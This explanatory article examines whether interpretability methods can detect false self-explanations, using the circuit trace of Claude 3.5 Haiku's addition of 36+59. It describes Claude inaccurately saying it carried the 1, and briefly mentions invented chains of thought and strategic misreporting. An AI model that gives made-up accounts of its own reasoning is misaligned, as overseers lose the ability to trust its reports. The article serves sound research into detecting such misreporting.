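# Can interpretability tools detect a model that invents its account of how it did arithmetic?

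## What it means for an explanation of a calculation to be false

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

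The model gave the right answer but a false explanation of how it calculated it. Tools from interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally, exposed this mismatch. It is harder to tell whether these tools can expose such mismatches in general, including when nobody knows beforehand how the model did the calculation. That depends partly on what "false" means for an explanation of this kind.

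### How a language model answers, and what happens when someone asks how

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a single character. At each step, the model turns the tokens so far into long lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The rules the layers use to add two numbers come from training, not from a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they are.

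Lindsey and colleagues asked for the sum in one word, so the model could not write out any working, and any adding it did happened inside its layers before "95" appeared. When they later asked about its method, the model ran again over a text containing the sum, the answer and the new question, and produced a likely continuation. That text held no record of how the model had reached the answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes a requested explanation as "simply another execution of the language model", with no more authority than any other output. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe, and argues that asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt makes no essential difference.

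But Sarkar's title claims too much. The argument holds only if no information about the first computation is accessible during the second. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, store some of their activations from earlier positions, and later computation can read them. A document used as a prompt in *Latent Introspection* (2026) makes this point about the architecture. The model may therefore have access to traces of the original sum while it writes its explanation, but experiments are needed to establish whether it uses them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to test this, which is to change a model's activations and see whether its answers to questions about its own state change to match. In some circumstances the models answered accurately, though the paper warns that apparent introspection "can be, and often is, an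 illusion".

Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer also matters, because only text written before the answer can help cause it. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) studied both orders. What a model writes about its method after answering is a self-explanation. Working that it writes before the final answer is a chain of thought, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as a stream of synthetic text on the way to an answer. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those tokens would have been part of the input when it produced "95", and the answer could have depended on them. Some authors, including Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), use "self-explanation" for both, which is convenient but hides this difference.

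### Four different errors

Suppose a model answers 85 to 36 + 59. Anyone with a calculator can tell that this is wrong without looking inside the model, but the model's explanation of how it got the answer may still be true. If the model lost the carry and reports that it added 3 and 5 to get 8, the report is accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out more generally that an incorrect prediction can come with an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind it.

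Claude gave the right answer but a false account of how it got there. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this, because every step in the account is correct: 6 and 9 make 15, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. The account is false because the model didn't take those steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls this confabulation and attributes it to training, in which models learn to write fluent text and pick up the way people explain their reasoning.

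A model can also make up its working before it answers. It might guess a number, or take one from a hint in the question, and then write steps that lead to it. This error is a bigger problem for anyone who reads chains of thought to check how a model reached its conclusion, because the invented steps look like an ordinary solution and appear where the real ones should be.

A false account is a deliberate lie only if the model has some accurate internal representation of what it did and gives a different account in pursuit of a goal, such as pleasing the user or concealing an objective. Barez and colleagues treat this separately, as strategic misreporting. Nothing in the addition case suggests strategic misreporting, and Lindsey and colleagues took the model's reply as a sign that it lacks insight into its own method. A tool can show that an account is false by showing that it differs from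 the computation, but this does not establish whether the model was able to give a true one.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Claude's account of the sum is very plausible, since a schoolteacher would accept it as correct.

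Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model would not need an explanation, and people who do not understand it can only judge how convincing the explanation sounds. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful reason for it. This may be the worst case, because the judge believes the prediction was based on that reason.

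An explanation's usefulness doesn't prove that it is true either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon do better with these explanations than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct outputs, but none of the explanations would reflect how the system made its decision.

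In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a given model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is evidence that explanations carry information about how models decide, but such a test shows little about whether an explanation of addition is true, because someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 and someone who believes that it combines an estimate with a last digit will both predict 95.

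Other tests that rely on inputs and outputs have related problems. A common one removes the words that an explanation identifies as important and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, can give different outputs in identical runs, and sometimes answer from stored knowledge even after the relevant words are removed. Such tests still have some value, but they cannot distinguish between two methods of addition that always give the same total. Researchers have to look at the activations to do that.

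### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. To look for a carry (the 1 that passes to the next column when digits add to 10 or more), they would run the model on thousands of sums, record its activations, label each sum "carry" or "no carry", and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on new sums, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. The model may not even have computed a carry, because a flexible probe can do some of the computation itself. The two-path method that Lindsey and colleagues found illustrates this. If a model represents "one number ends in 9" and "the sum ends in 5", a probe can infer that a carry must have occurred, even if no step in the model's calculation used one.

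One safeguard, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels as well. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to fit data. A large gap between the two scores, called high selectivity, is better evidence that the information is present in the model, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

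An intervention deliberately changes a model's activations to test the effect. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They had found patterns in the activations, called features, that represent Texas and California. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that changing the representation changes the answer, but not how large a part the representation plays in an undisturbed run. In another experiment, on questions about unfamiliar people, the same researchers had to push features well beyond their natural strength to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. If an intervention doesn't change the answer, the representation may still have been in use, because the model may have a second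 route to the same answer.

Activation patching is an intervention that copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model adds 36 + 59 in one run and 16 + 27, which is 43, in a second. A researcher copies the activations of one component from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from 95 to 93, the component seems to supply the last digit. If it changes to 43, the component supplies the whole sum. Barez and colleagues define the size of the effect as

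$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

where M is a score for the output, for example how strongly the model favours 95 over 93. Like other interventions, patching shows influence. A claim that the model *uses* a component for a task needs further tests: whether the behaviour suffers when researchers remove the component, and whether it survives when they leave the component in place and disrupt everything else. Barez and colleagues note that the sets of components that researchers identify rarely pass both tests while remaining small, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

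Researchers use circuit tracing to try to describe how a model gets from question to answer. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced the method and is the companion to the study of Claude. The team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are rarely active and easier to interpret. Substituting the transcoder for those layers gives a replacement model. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token, showing which features influenced other features and the output. In the Dallas example, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin".

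Of the four, such a graph comes closest to showing what the model uses. But it describes the replacement model, which may not take the same steps as the original. Researchers call the match between those steps mechanistic faithfulness, a term that here applies to the tool's description and not to the model's own explanations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. They report gaining satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

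### What detection would require

Detecting a false explanation means comparing it with the model's calculation, so the explanation must be specific enough to test. "I carried the 1" implies that the model derived a carry from 6 and 9 and that the tens digit depended on it, so cancelling the carry should turn 95 into 85. "I worked it out in my head" is too vague to test this way. It also helps if the explanation is stable. Barez and colleagues warn that models can give contradictory explanations when a question is reworded, and recommend asking in several ways.

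To judge whether an explanation is false, researchers need a trustworthy account of the computation that does not rely on the explanation. Barez and colleagues suggest checking a model's reports against interventions and then against other methods, such as probes and traced circuits, so that the verdict does not depend on one tool. Researchers cannot use the textbook method as the standard. Jacovi and Goldberg caution against human answer keys because they reflect people's beliefs about what the model *should* do, which may well differ from what it does.

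The next requirement is a rule for comparing the explanation with the computation. An explanation of a sentence or two leaves out nearly all of the enormous number of activations in the computation. If a model reports only that it worked out the last digit from 6 and 9, the rule has to determine whether that report is false or merely incomplete. A rule that demanded a full match would make every explanation false, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. The rule also has to be set before the results come in, or researchers will fit it to them. Lindsey and colleagues took a related precaution when they labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of their interventions.

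Finally, researchers need to know how often a detector misses false explanations and how often it raises false alarms by flagging faithful ones. The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common false explanations are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations are false, and a detector catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 45 false explanations and 95 faithful ones, so most of its alarms will be mistaken. To estimate these error rates, researchers need a collection of explanations that they already know, by other means, to be faithful or false. A few striking cases are not enough, and Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often present carefully selected examples without reporting failures or how many cases the method covers.

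## Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku

The independent account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 comes from circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues developed on that model and on a small research model with 18 layers. Two-digit addition suits the method well because, unlike medicine or poetry, it has few enough possible inputs to test them all. The researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly which ones activate each feature.

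### From neurons to features

Circuit tracing works with the transcoder's features instead of neurons, the individual units inside the MLP layers, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A researcher who finds an active neuron may therefore still not know what it contributes.

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. Each transcoder feature belongs to one layer, where it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. If the total exceeds the feature's threshold, the total becomes the feature's activation. Otherwise, the activation is zero. An active feature then contributes to the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output in its own layer and in every later layer. In symbols:

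$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of the MLP output. JumpReLU is the threshold rule, and the matrices $W$ are the transcoder's learned weights.

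Training penalises the transcoder for differing from the real MLP output and for using many features at once. The first penalty pushes it towards accuracy and the second towards readability, so the researchers have to choose a balance. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features on about 16 billion tokens. On average, about 235 features were active at each token.

Features that write to many layers make the graphs shorter. Ameisen and colleagues compared this design with one that has a separate transcoder for each layer, using a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country to be filled in. The layer-by-layer version produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model really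 does pass the information along in several steps.

### Freezing attention and measuring influence

The replacement model makes small errors that can grow from layer to layer, so the researchers build a version of it that works only for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the earlier ones. They freeze these patterns, along with the factors the model uses to rescale the residual stream. They also measure the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and add it back as a fixed correction.

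The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections would force this match with any set of features, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Freezing attention and rescaling makes influence easy to calculate, because one feature's direct effect on another becomes a simple multiplication. However, because attention is frozen, the graph can show information moving from "36" to a later token, but not why the attention layers moved it.

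The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature on this prompt. The effective weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that each unit of this activation adds to the target's input. It sums over all the routes that run through the residual stream and the frozen attention without passing through another feature.

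Suppose the target feature has a threshold of 3 (all numbers here are invented). A feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so its edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature for "ends in 9" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.6, so its edge is 1.8. An error node adds 0.2. The target's input is 2 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 4, so it becomes active. Without the "ends in 6" feature, the input would be only 2 and the target would stay inactive. Another feature might have a weight of 5, but if it is inactive on this prompt, its edge is 5 × 0 = 0. An edge therefore measures influence on one prompt, and a feature with no influence here could still affect the target on other prompts through its weight.

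### Pruning, labelling and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, most of which hardly matter. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges. If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, the path counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding up the paths of every length gives

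$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ is now the table of rescaled edges, $I$ is the identity matrix and $B$ contains the total influence of every node on every other. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. They chose these cut-offs by hand to keep the graphs readable, so a missing node may have had some influence.

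Others now use the same procedure. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making such graphs of open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a version that traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. But Claude's parameters are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the Haiku experiments.

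The features in a pruned graph have only numbers, so the researchers have to work out what they mean. They label a feature by reading passages in which it is active and looking at which tokens it makes more likely. They then group features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams of the addition circuit therefore depend on human judgement as well as measurements.

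### Checking each feature on 10,000 sums

Feature labels can be wrong even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because, when it was active in ordinary text, the next token tended to end in 5. The feature actually responds more specifically, to a 6 and a 9.

They found such mistakes with operand plots. For each feature, they ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" and recorded its activation at the equals sign. The plot is a 100-by-100 grid with a on one axis and b on the other, and a cell is coloured if the feature is active for that sum. The plot therefore shows every sum in this set that the feature responds to.

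Different kinds of feature make different patterns:

- A feature that depends on one of the two numbers makes horizontal or vertical stripes. "Add something ending in 9" gives a stripe at 9, 19, 29 and so on.
- A feature that depends on a property of each number makes a grid of separate points or blotches. The researchers call these lookup table features, because they work like entries in an addition table.
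- A feature that depends on the total makes diagonal stripes, because all the pairs with the same total lie on a diagonal.

A true "sum ends in 5" feature would be active in 1,000 of the 10,000 cells, including 2 + 3 and 47 + 8. The feature the team mislabelled was inactive on both of those sums but active on pairs such as 36 and 59.

### The path from 36 and 59 to 95

Ameisen and colleagues used the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They included "calc:" because it helps the smaller, 18-layer model they wanted to compare with Claude, which doesn't need it. Claude got all of these two-digit prompts right, while the 18-layer model got 98.6% right.

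At the tokens for 36 and 59, features represent the exact numbers, their last digits and their approximate sizes. 36 activates features the researchers label "_6" and "~30", and 59 activates "_9" and "~59", where an underscore stands for any digit and a tilde means "about". The attention layers carry this information to the equals sign, where most of the calculation happens.

One path in the model works out the last digit of the sum. The feature for numbers ending in 9 ("_9") feeds a feature for "add something ending in 9". That feature and the one for numbers ending in 6 ("_6") feed the lookup feature "_6 + _9", which feeds "sum ends in 5". This path would work the same way if the first number were 86 instead of 36.

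Meanwhile, other features estimate the size of the total. A feature for "add something near 57" feeds a lookup feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds "sum near 92". A rougher lookup feature represents "about 40 plus about 50". Ameisen and colleagues describe two paths, one of moderate and one of low precision, while Lindsey and colleagues combine them into one in their shorter account. The labels indicate only roughly where each feature responds, so they do not form an exact calculation (36 + 57 is 93, and 36 + 60 is 96).

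These two results are enough to determine the answer. Suppose the estimate narrows the total to the ten numbers from 87 to 96. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, here 95. The estimate could be off by several units and still lead to 95. If the window runs from five below the estimate to four above it, any estimate from 91 to 100 leads to 95, while an estimate of 90 leads to 85.

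Each path raises the scores of the outputs that fit it, and the scores add up; the model doesn't literally list numbers and cross them out. If, for illustration, the estimate adds 3 points to every number from 87 to 96 and the last-digit path adds 3 points to every number ending in 5, then 85 and 92 get 3 points each and 95 gets 6. Late in the network, a feature for "sum ends in 95" appears, and the model outputs 95. Before the last few layers, almost none of the features represent the complete answer.

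Claude's circuit gets the tens digit from an estimate of the whole total, which is already in the nineties. It therefore doesn't need the carry used in school arithmetic, where the 1 from 6 + 9 turns 80 into 90. Yet Claude's own explanation said that it carried the 1.

Claude might use a different method in conversation than it does with the shorter prompt, which would weaken the comparison with that explanation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also traced how Claude produced the answer 95 in their conversation with it, and found the same set of input, addition, lookup and sum features in both cases.

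The connections extend beyond this sum. Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. "_6 + _9" also feeds features for totals of 15, 25, 35 and 65, which probably become active when the size estimate matches them. "Sum ends in 5" receives input from other entries in the addition table, including "_4 + _1" and "_8 + _7". These connections make it unlikely that Claude has just memorised 36 + 59, although it does seem to have memorised the addition table for single digits.

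### Why the model needs a lookup step

The model has separate features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and 4 + 1, though all three lead to "sum ends in 5", because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues explain this limit with what they call the parallelogram constraint.

A feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold. If it reads only the two numbers $a$ and $b$, its total has the form

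$$f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

where $u(a)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(b)$ is the contribution of the second, and $c$ is a constant. Choose $c$ so that the feature is active when $f$ is greater than zero. Now suppose that we want a feature that is active whenever the sum is 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But adding the formula for these two cases gives the same contributions as adding it for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

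$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If both terms on the left are positive, the total on the right is positive too, so at least one of the terms there must be positive. Whatever the weights, the feature will therefore also be active for 1 + 3, which is 4, or for 2 + 4, which is 6.

An intermediate step solves the problem. One feature can detect "1 and 4" if each number contributes 1 and the constant is −1.5, so that the total is 0.5 when both are present and −0.5 when only one is. Another feature can detect "2 and 3" in the same way. A feature in a later layer then becomes active if either of them is active, so it responds to a sum of 5 but not to 4 or 6. The lookup features in Claude's graph perform this intermediate step, using last digits or approximate sizes instead of exact numbers.

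The argument supports the graph without relying on anyone's reading of example texts. Given how neurons and transcoder features work, there has to be an intermediate step between the separate numbers and a general property of their sum. The argument does not prove that Claude uses the particular lookup features the transcoder found. To show that, the researchers had to intervene on the model.

### What happens when researchers suppress parts of the circuit

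To intervene, the researchers run the original model normally and record the output of each MLP layer. They then run the model again, replacing each MLP output up to a chosen layer with the recorded one, altered to weaken or strengthen the chosen features. After that layer, the MLP layers run as usual, so changes can spread, but the attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

To "suppress" a feature here, Ameisen and colleagues push it to a negative value rather than just switching it off, because, as in the experiments on unfamiliar people, a gentler change often has too little effect. They describe this value in the text as the negative of the original activation, but their chart of the addition results shows a factor of −2. Either way, the model receives a signal that it might never produce in normal use, which can have side effects.

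Some of the results are also much stronger evidence than others. If the graph has an edge from one feature to another, suppressing the first will almost automatically suppress the second, because the same weights determine both the edge and the effect of the intervention. Predictions about effects further along, and especially about the model's answer, test the graph better because they could turn out to be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues also regard changes in the output as the most important test.

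Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path, including "_6 + _9", "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 95", but left most of the size path intact, including "sum near 92". When the researchers suppressed "_6", Claude confidently answered 98.

Ameisen and colleagues offer an explanation for the 8. If the 6 is gone and the 9 somehow counts twice, the last digits give 9 + 9 = 18, which ends in 8, while the size path keeps the answer in the nineties. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should leave two sixes and give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the answer was 91. They report this mismatch and advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

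The explanation for the 8 therefore fits only one of two cases and has little support. The separation of the two paths has more support, because both interventions changed the last digit and left the first digit at 9.

The 98 also doesn't fit easily with a ten-wide window. In the window from 87 to 96, the number ending in 8 is 88. The answer may be higher because the size path contains several overlapping estimates. "About 36 plus about 60" points to 96, and a window around 96 would include both 95 and 98. The negative push may also have distorted the estimate. The window shows why a rough size and a last digit are *sufficient* for the right answer, but it is too simple to predict the model's output after an intervention.

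Next, the researchers suppressed the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers, "~30" and "~59". This weakened the rough lookup features and the estimate of the sum, but did not affect the last-digit path. Together with the first results, this shows that the two paths are largely independent until late in the calculation. If Claude had worked out the last digit by first estimating the total, or had obtained the total from the last digits, disrupting one path should have disrupted the other.

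The researchers also suppressed features later in the computation. Suppressing "_6 + _9" spread the model's output over a range of 5 instead of concentrating it on 95, as expected if this lookup feature supplies the last digit and the remaining features only represent the total to within a few units. Suppressing "sum ends in 95" produced an even wider spread, which they think may come from the "sum near 92" features.

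### The same feature in tables and citations

The lookup feature "_6 + _9" is also active in many texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues noticed this when they read the passages that activate it most strongly.

One passage is a table of astronomical observations with start and end times. The earlier observations lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The next one begins at minute 6, and the feature is active where the model has to predict the end minute, 45. Anyone who read only the text at that position would see a column of figures and might not realise that the task involved addition. Another passage is a table of costs that rise by a steady amount each month.

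The strangest case is a citation of an article in the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, from 1995. The first volume came out in 1960, so if the journal publishes one volume a year, the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature is active just before the year, where the model has to predict it. Lindsey and colleagues traced this prediction and found five features they recognised from the simple sums. These worked with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years that end in 0.

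The researchers then replaced "_6 + _9" with the lookup feature "_9 + _9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is better evidence about the feature's role than the 98 in the original sum, because the researchers substituted a specific alternative and could work out its effect beforehand, instead of removing a digit and then interpreting what was left. Suppressing the feature without replacing it also changed the prediction. The feature's direct effect on the output was weak, and most of the change came through the later sum features, as the graph would suggest.

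The feature is unlikely to be a quirk of the "calc:" prompt, because the model reuses it in such different texts. The graph of 36 + 59 also leaves out much of what the model must do in those texts. Before it can use its addition circuit on a citation, the model has to recognise that the year depends on a sum and find the two numbers, one of which isn't in the text. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it does this across all these cases.

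The model can also use a sum without outputting it. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a line of code containing "(4 + 5) * 3", it correctly completed the line with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted the output "9", as they would in a simple sum. But other features represented the multiplication still to come, and when these were active, the features for 4 + 5 also activated later features that represent 9 as an intermediate result. A researcher who found only the effect on the output "9" would therefore have misjudged how the model used the sum.

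### Similar features in another model

All the results on Claude depend on one company's transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features without a transcoder. They traced influence directly between the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weights model from Meta, on the same range of 10,000 sums.

For each last digit from 0 to 9, they looked for neurons whose influence on the answer distinguished sums with that last digit from all the others. They scored each neuron on a scale where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect separation. For every digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. The best neuron for sums ending in 5 scored 0.995. Plotted on a grid like those for Claude, the best neurons showed clean diagonal stripes.

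Impressive patterns can appear by chance in a network with many thousands of neurons, so Arora and colleagues also searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers other than 10. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier than those for the last digit, and the researchers suggest that they may be estimating the total instead. That would resemble how Claude computes the last digit and estimates the total separately. Because the search covered only properties of the sum, it doesn't test whether Llama uses lookup features like "_6 + _9".

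In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined transcoders trained on individual layers of open models and found that many features, especially in later layers, closely match single neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the matching features that matter for arithmetic cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. They also found a weaker group of arithmetic features that matched neurons less closely, and concluded that these were artifacts of training the transcoder. A feature can therefore have a tidy operand plot without corresponding to anything the model uses, so the interventions on Claude are stronger evidence than the plots.

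## What Claude said it did, and why the account was wrong

After tracing the sum, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe the method it had used. They gave it 36 + 59 and told it to answer in one word, and it replied "95". When they asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?", Claude said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

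Someone who had used the school method could truthfully have given this exact reply. Some parts of Claude's reply differ more from the traced circuit than others.

### The reply, clause by clause

The statement about the ones is partly right. In the circuit, the lookup feature "_6 + _9" combines the last digits of the two numbers and feeds the "sum ends in 5" feature. "Added" is a loose word for looking up an entry in a memorised table, but many people have memorised the same table, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, and nobody would object if they said they had added 6 and 9. The 15 is more doubtful, because the path the researchers found contributes a last digit, 5, to the answer. The school method also needs the ten in 15 for its next step, and the circuit has no such step.

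The carry has no counterpart in the graph, because the size path already puts the total in the nineties.

The graph also has no step that adds 3, 5 and 1. The features on the size path respond to numbers of roughly a certain size, not to digits in the tens column. The path receives no carried 1 from the ones column, even if one charitably calls it a crude way of adding the tens. The word "then" is also wrong, because it implies that the tens had to be added after the ones, when the two paths run in parallel until late in the calculation.

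A short, faithful reply might have been, "6 and 9 give a number ending in 5, the total is somewhere in the low nineties, and 95 fits both." Claude's reply left out the estimate.

Claude's claim that it "carried the 1" could be called true at a coarser level of description, because any method that always gives the right sum must take account of the carry somehow. But in that sense every model that adds correctly carries the 1, so the claim doesn't explain how Claude did the addition.

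Researchers could test the more specific claim, that the tens digit depended on a carry, by replacing "_6 + _9" with "_4 + _1", another lookup feature that leads to "sum ends in 5" but involves no carry. If Claude carries, the answer should drop to 85. If the size path sets the first digit, the answer should stay at 95. The earlier suppression experiments distinguish these possibilities less clearly. Ameisen and colleagues suggested that when they suppressed one last digit, the other might have counted twice, and 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also produce a carry.

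The missing carry is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the graph is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues warn that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the model could perform a carry in a part they didn't describe. The better evidence against Claude's account is that they found another source for the tens digit.

### What the researchers did not trace

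The comparison at least uses the right computation, because the researchers also traced "95" within the conversation itself. The follow-up question came after the model had answered, so it could not have changed how the model reached that answer.

However, the researchers did not trace the words of the explanation. There is no published graph for "carried", so it isn't known what led Claude to write it. The word may have come from a general pattern for explaining sums, or stored activations from the original calculation may have contributed.

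It is also a single exchange. Lindsey and colleagues use their case studies to show that certain mechanisms exist, and they don't report how often Claude's explanations of arithmetic are wrong. It would be useful to know whether Claude gives the same explanation for every sum, whether it ever mentions an estimate, and whether it claims to have carried a 1 in 32 + 45, where there is nothing to carry.

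There appears to be no published study that asks a newer model the same question and compares its reply with a traced calculation. The result of such a study would now be harder to interpret, because the original study came out in March 2025 and models trained on later text may have learned from it how Claude adds 36 and 59. They could describe an estimate and a last digit without drawing on their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives a similar example: a model can correctly call itself a transformer simply because its training taught it to.

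### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude can add without "metacognitive" insight (knowledge of its own thinking) into how it does so. They attribute this to Claude having learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but having learned to add in its head as training adjusted the network until its answers came out right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, makes the same suggestion more cautiously. It says Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies, perhaps because it had no human descriptions of this kind of mental arithmetic to learn from.

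This would explain why the false account is so conventional. If this is right, two models that add in different ways but learned from similar text should explain their sums in the same way.

But separate learning does not by itself explain the mismatch, because a model can sometimes describe a skill that it learned only from examples. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. Each character scored an option on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height:

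$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4 + w_5x_5$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the option's attributes, put on a common scale, and $w_1$ to $w_5$ are weights that express how much the character likes or dislikes each one. The researchers drew the weights at random and never showed them to the models, which saw only 50 choices per character. They then used new choices to work out which weights the models were actually using, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

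The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, without this training, the same questions, and the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

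These models therefore gave fairly accurate reports of something that no text had described to them. Preferences about condos may be easier to report than a method of addition, though, because five weights are simpler than a circuit. For addition, the model has also learned an explanation from many textbooks, which it could give instead of an accurate one. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether their models introspected, since training on the choices may have separately taught them to produce matching reports.

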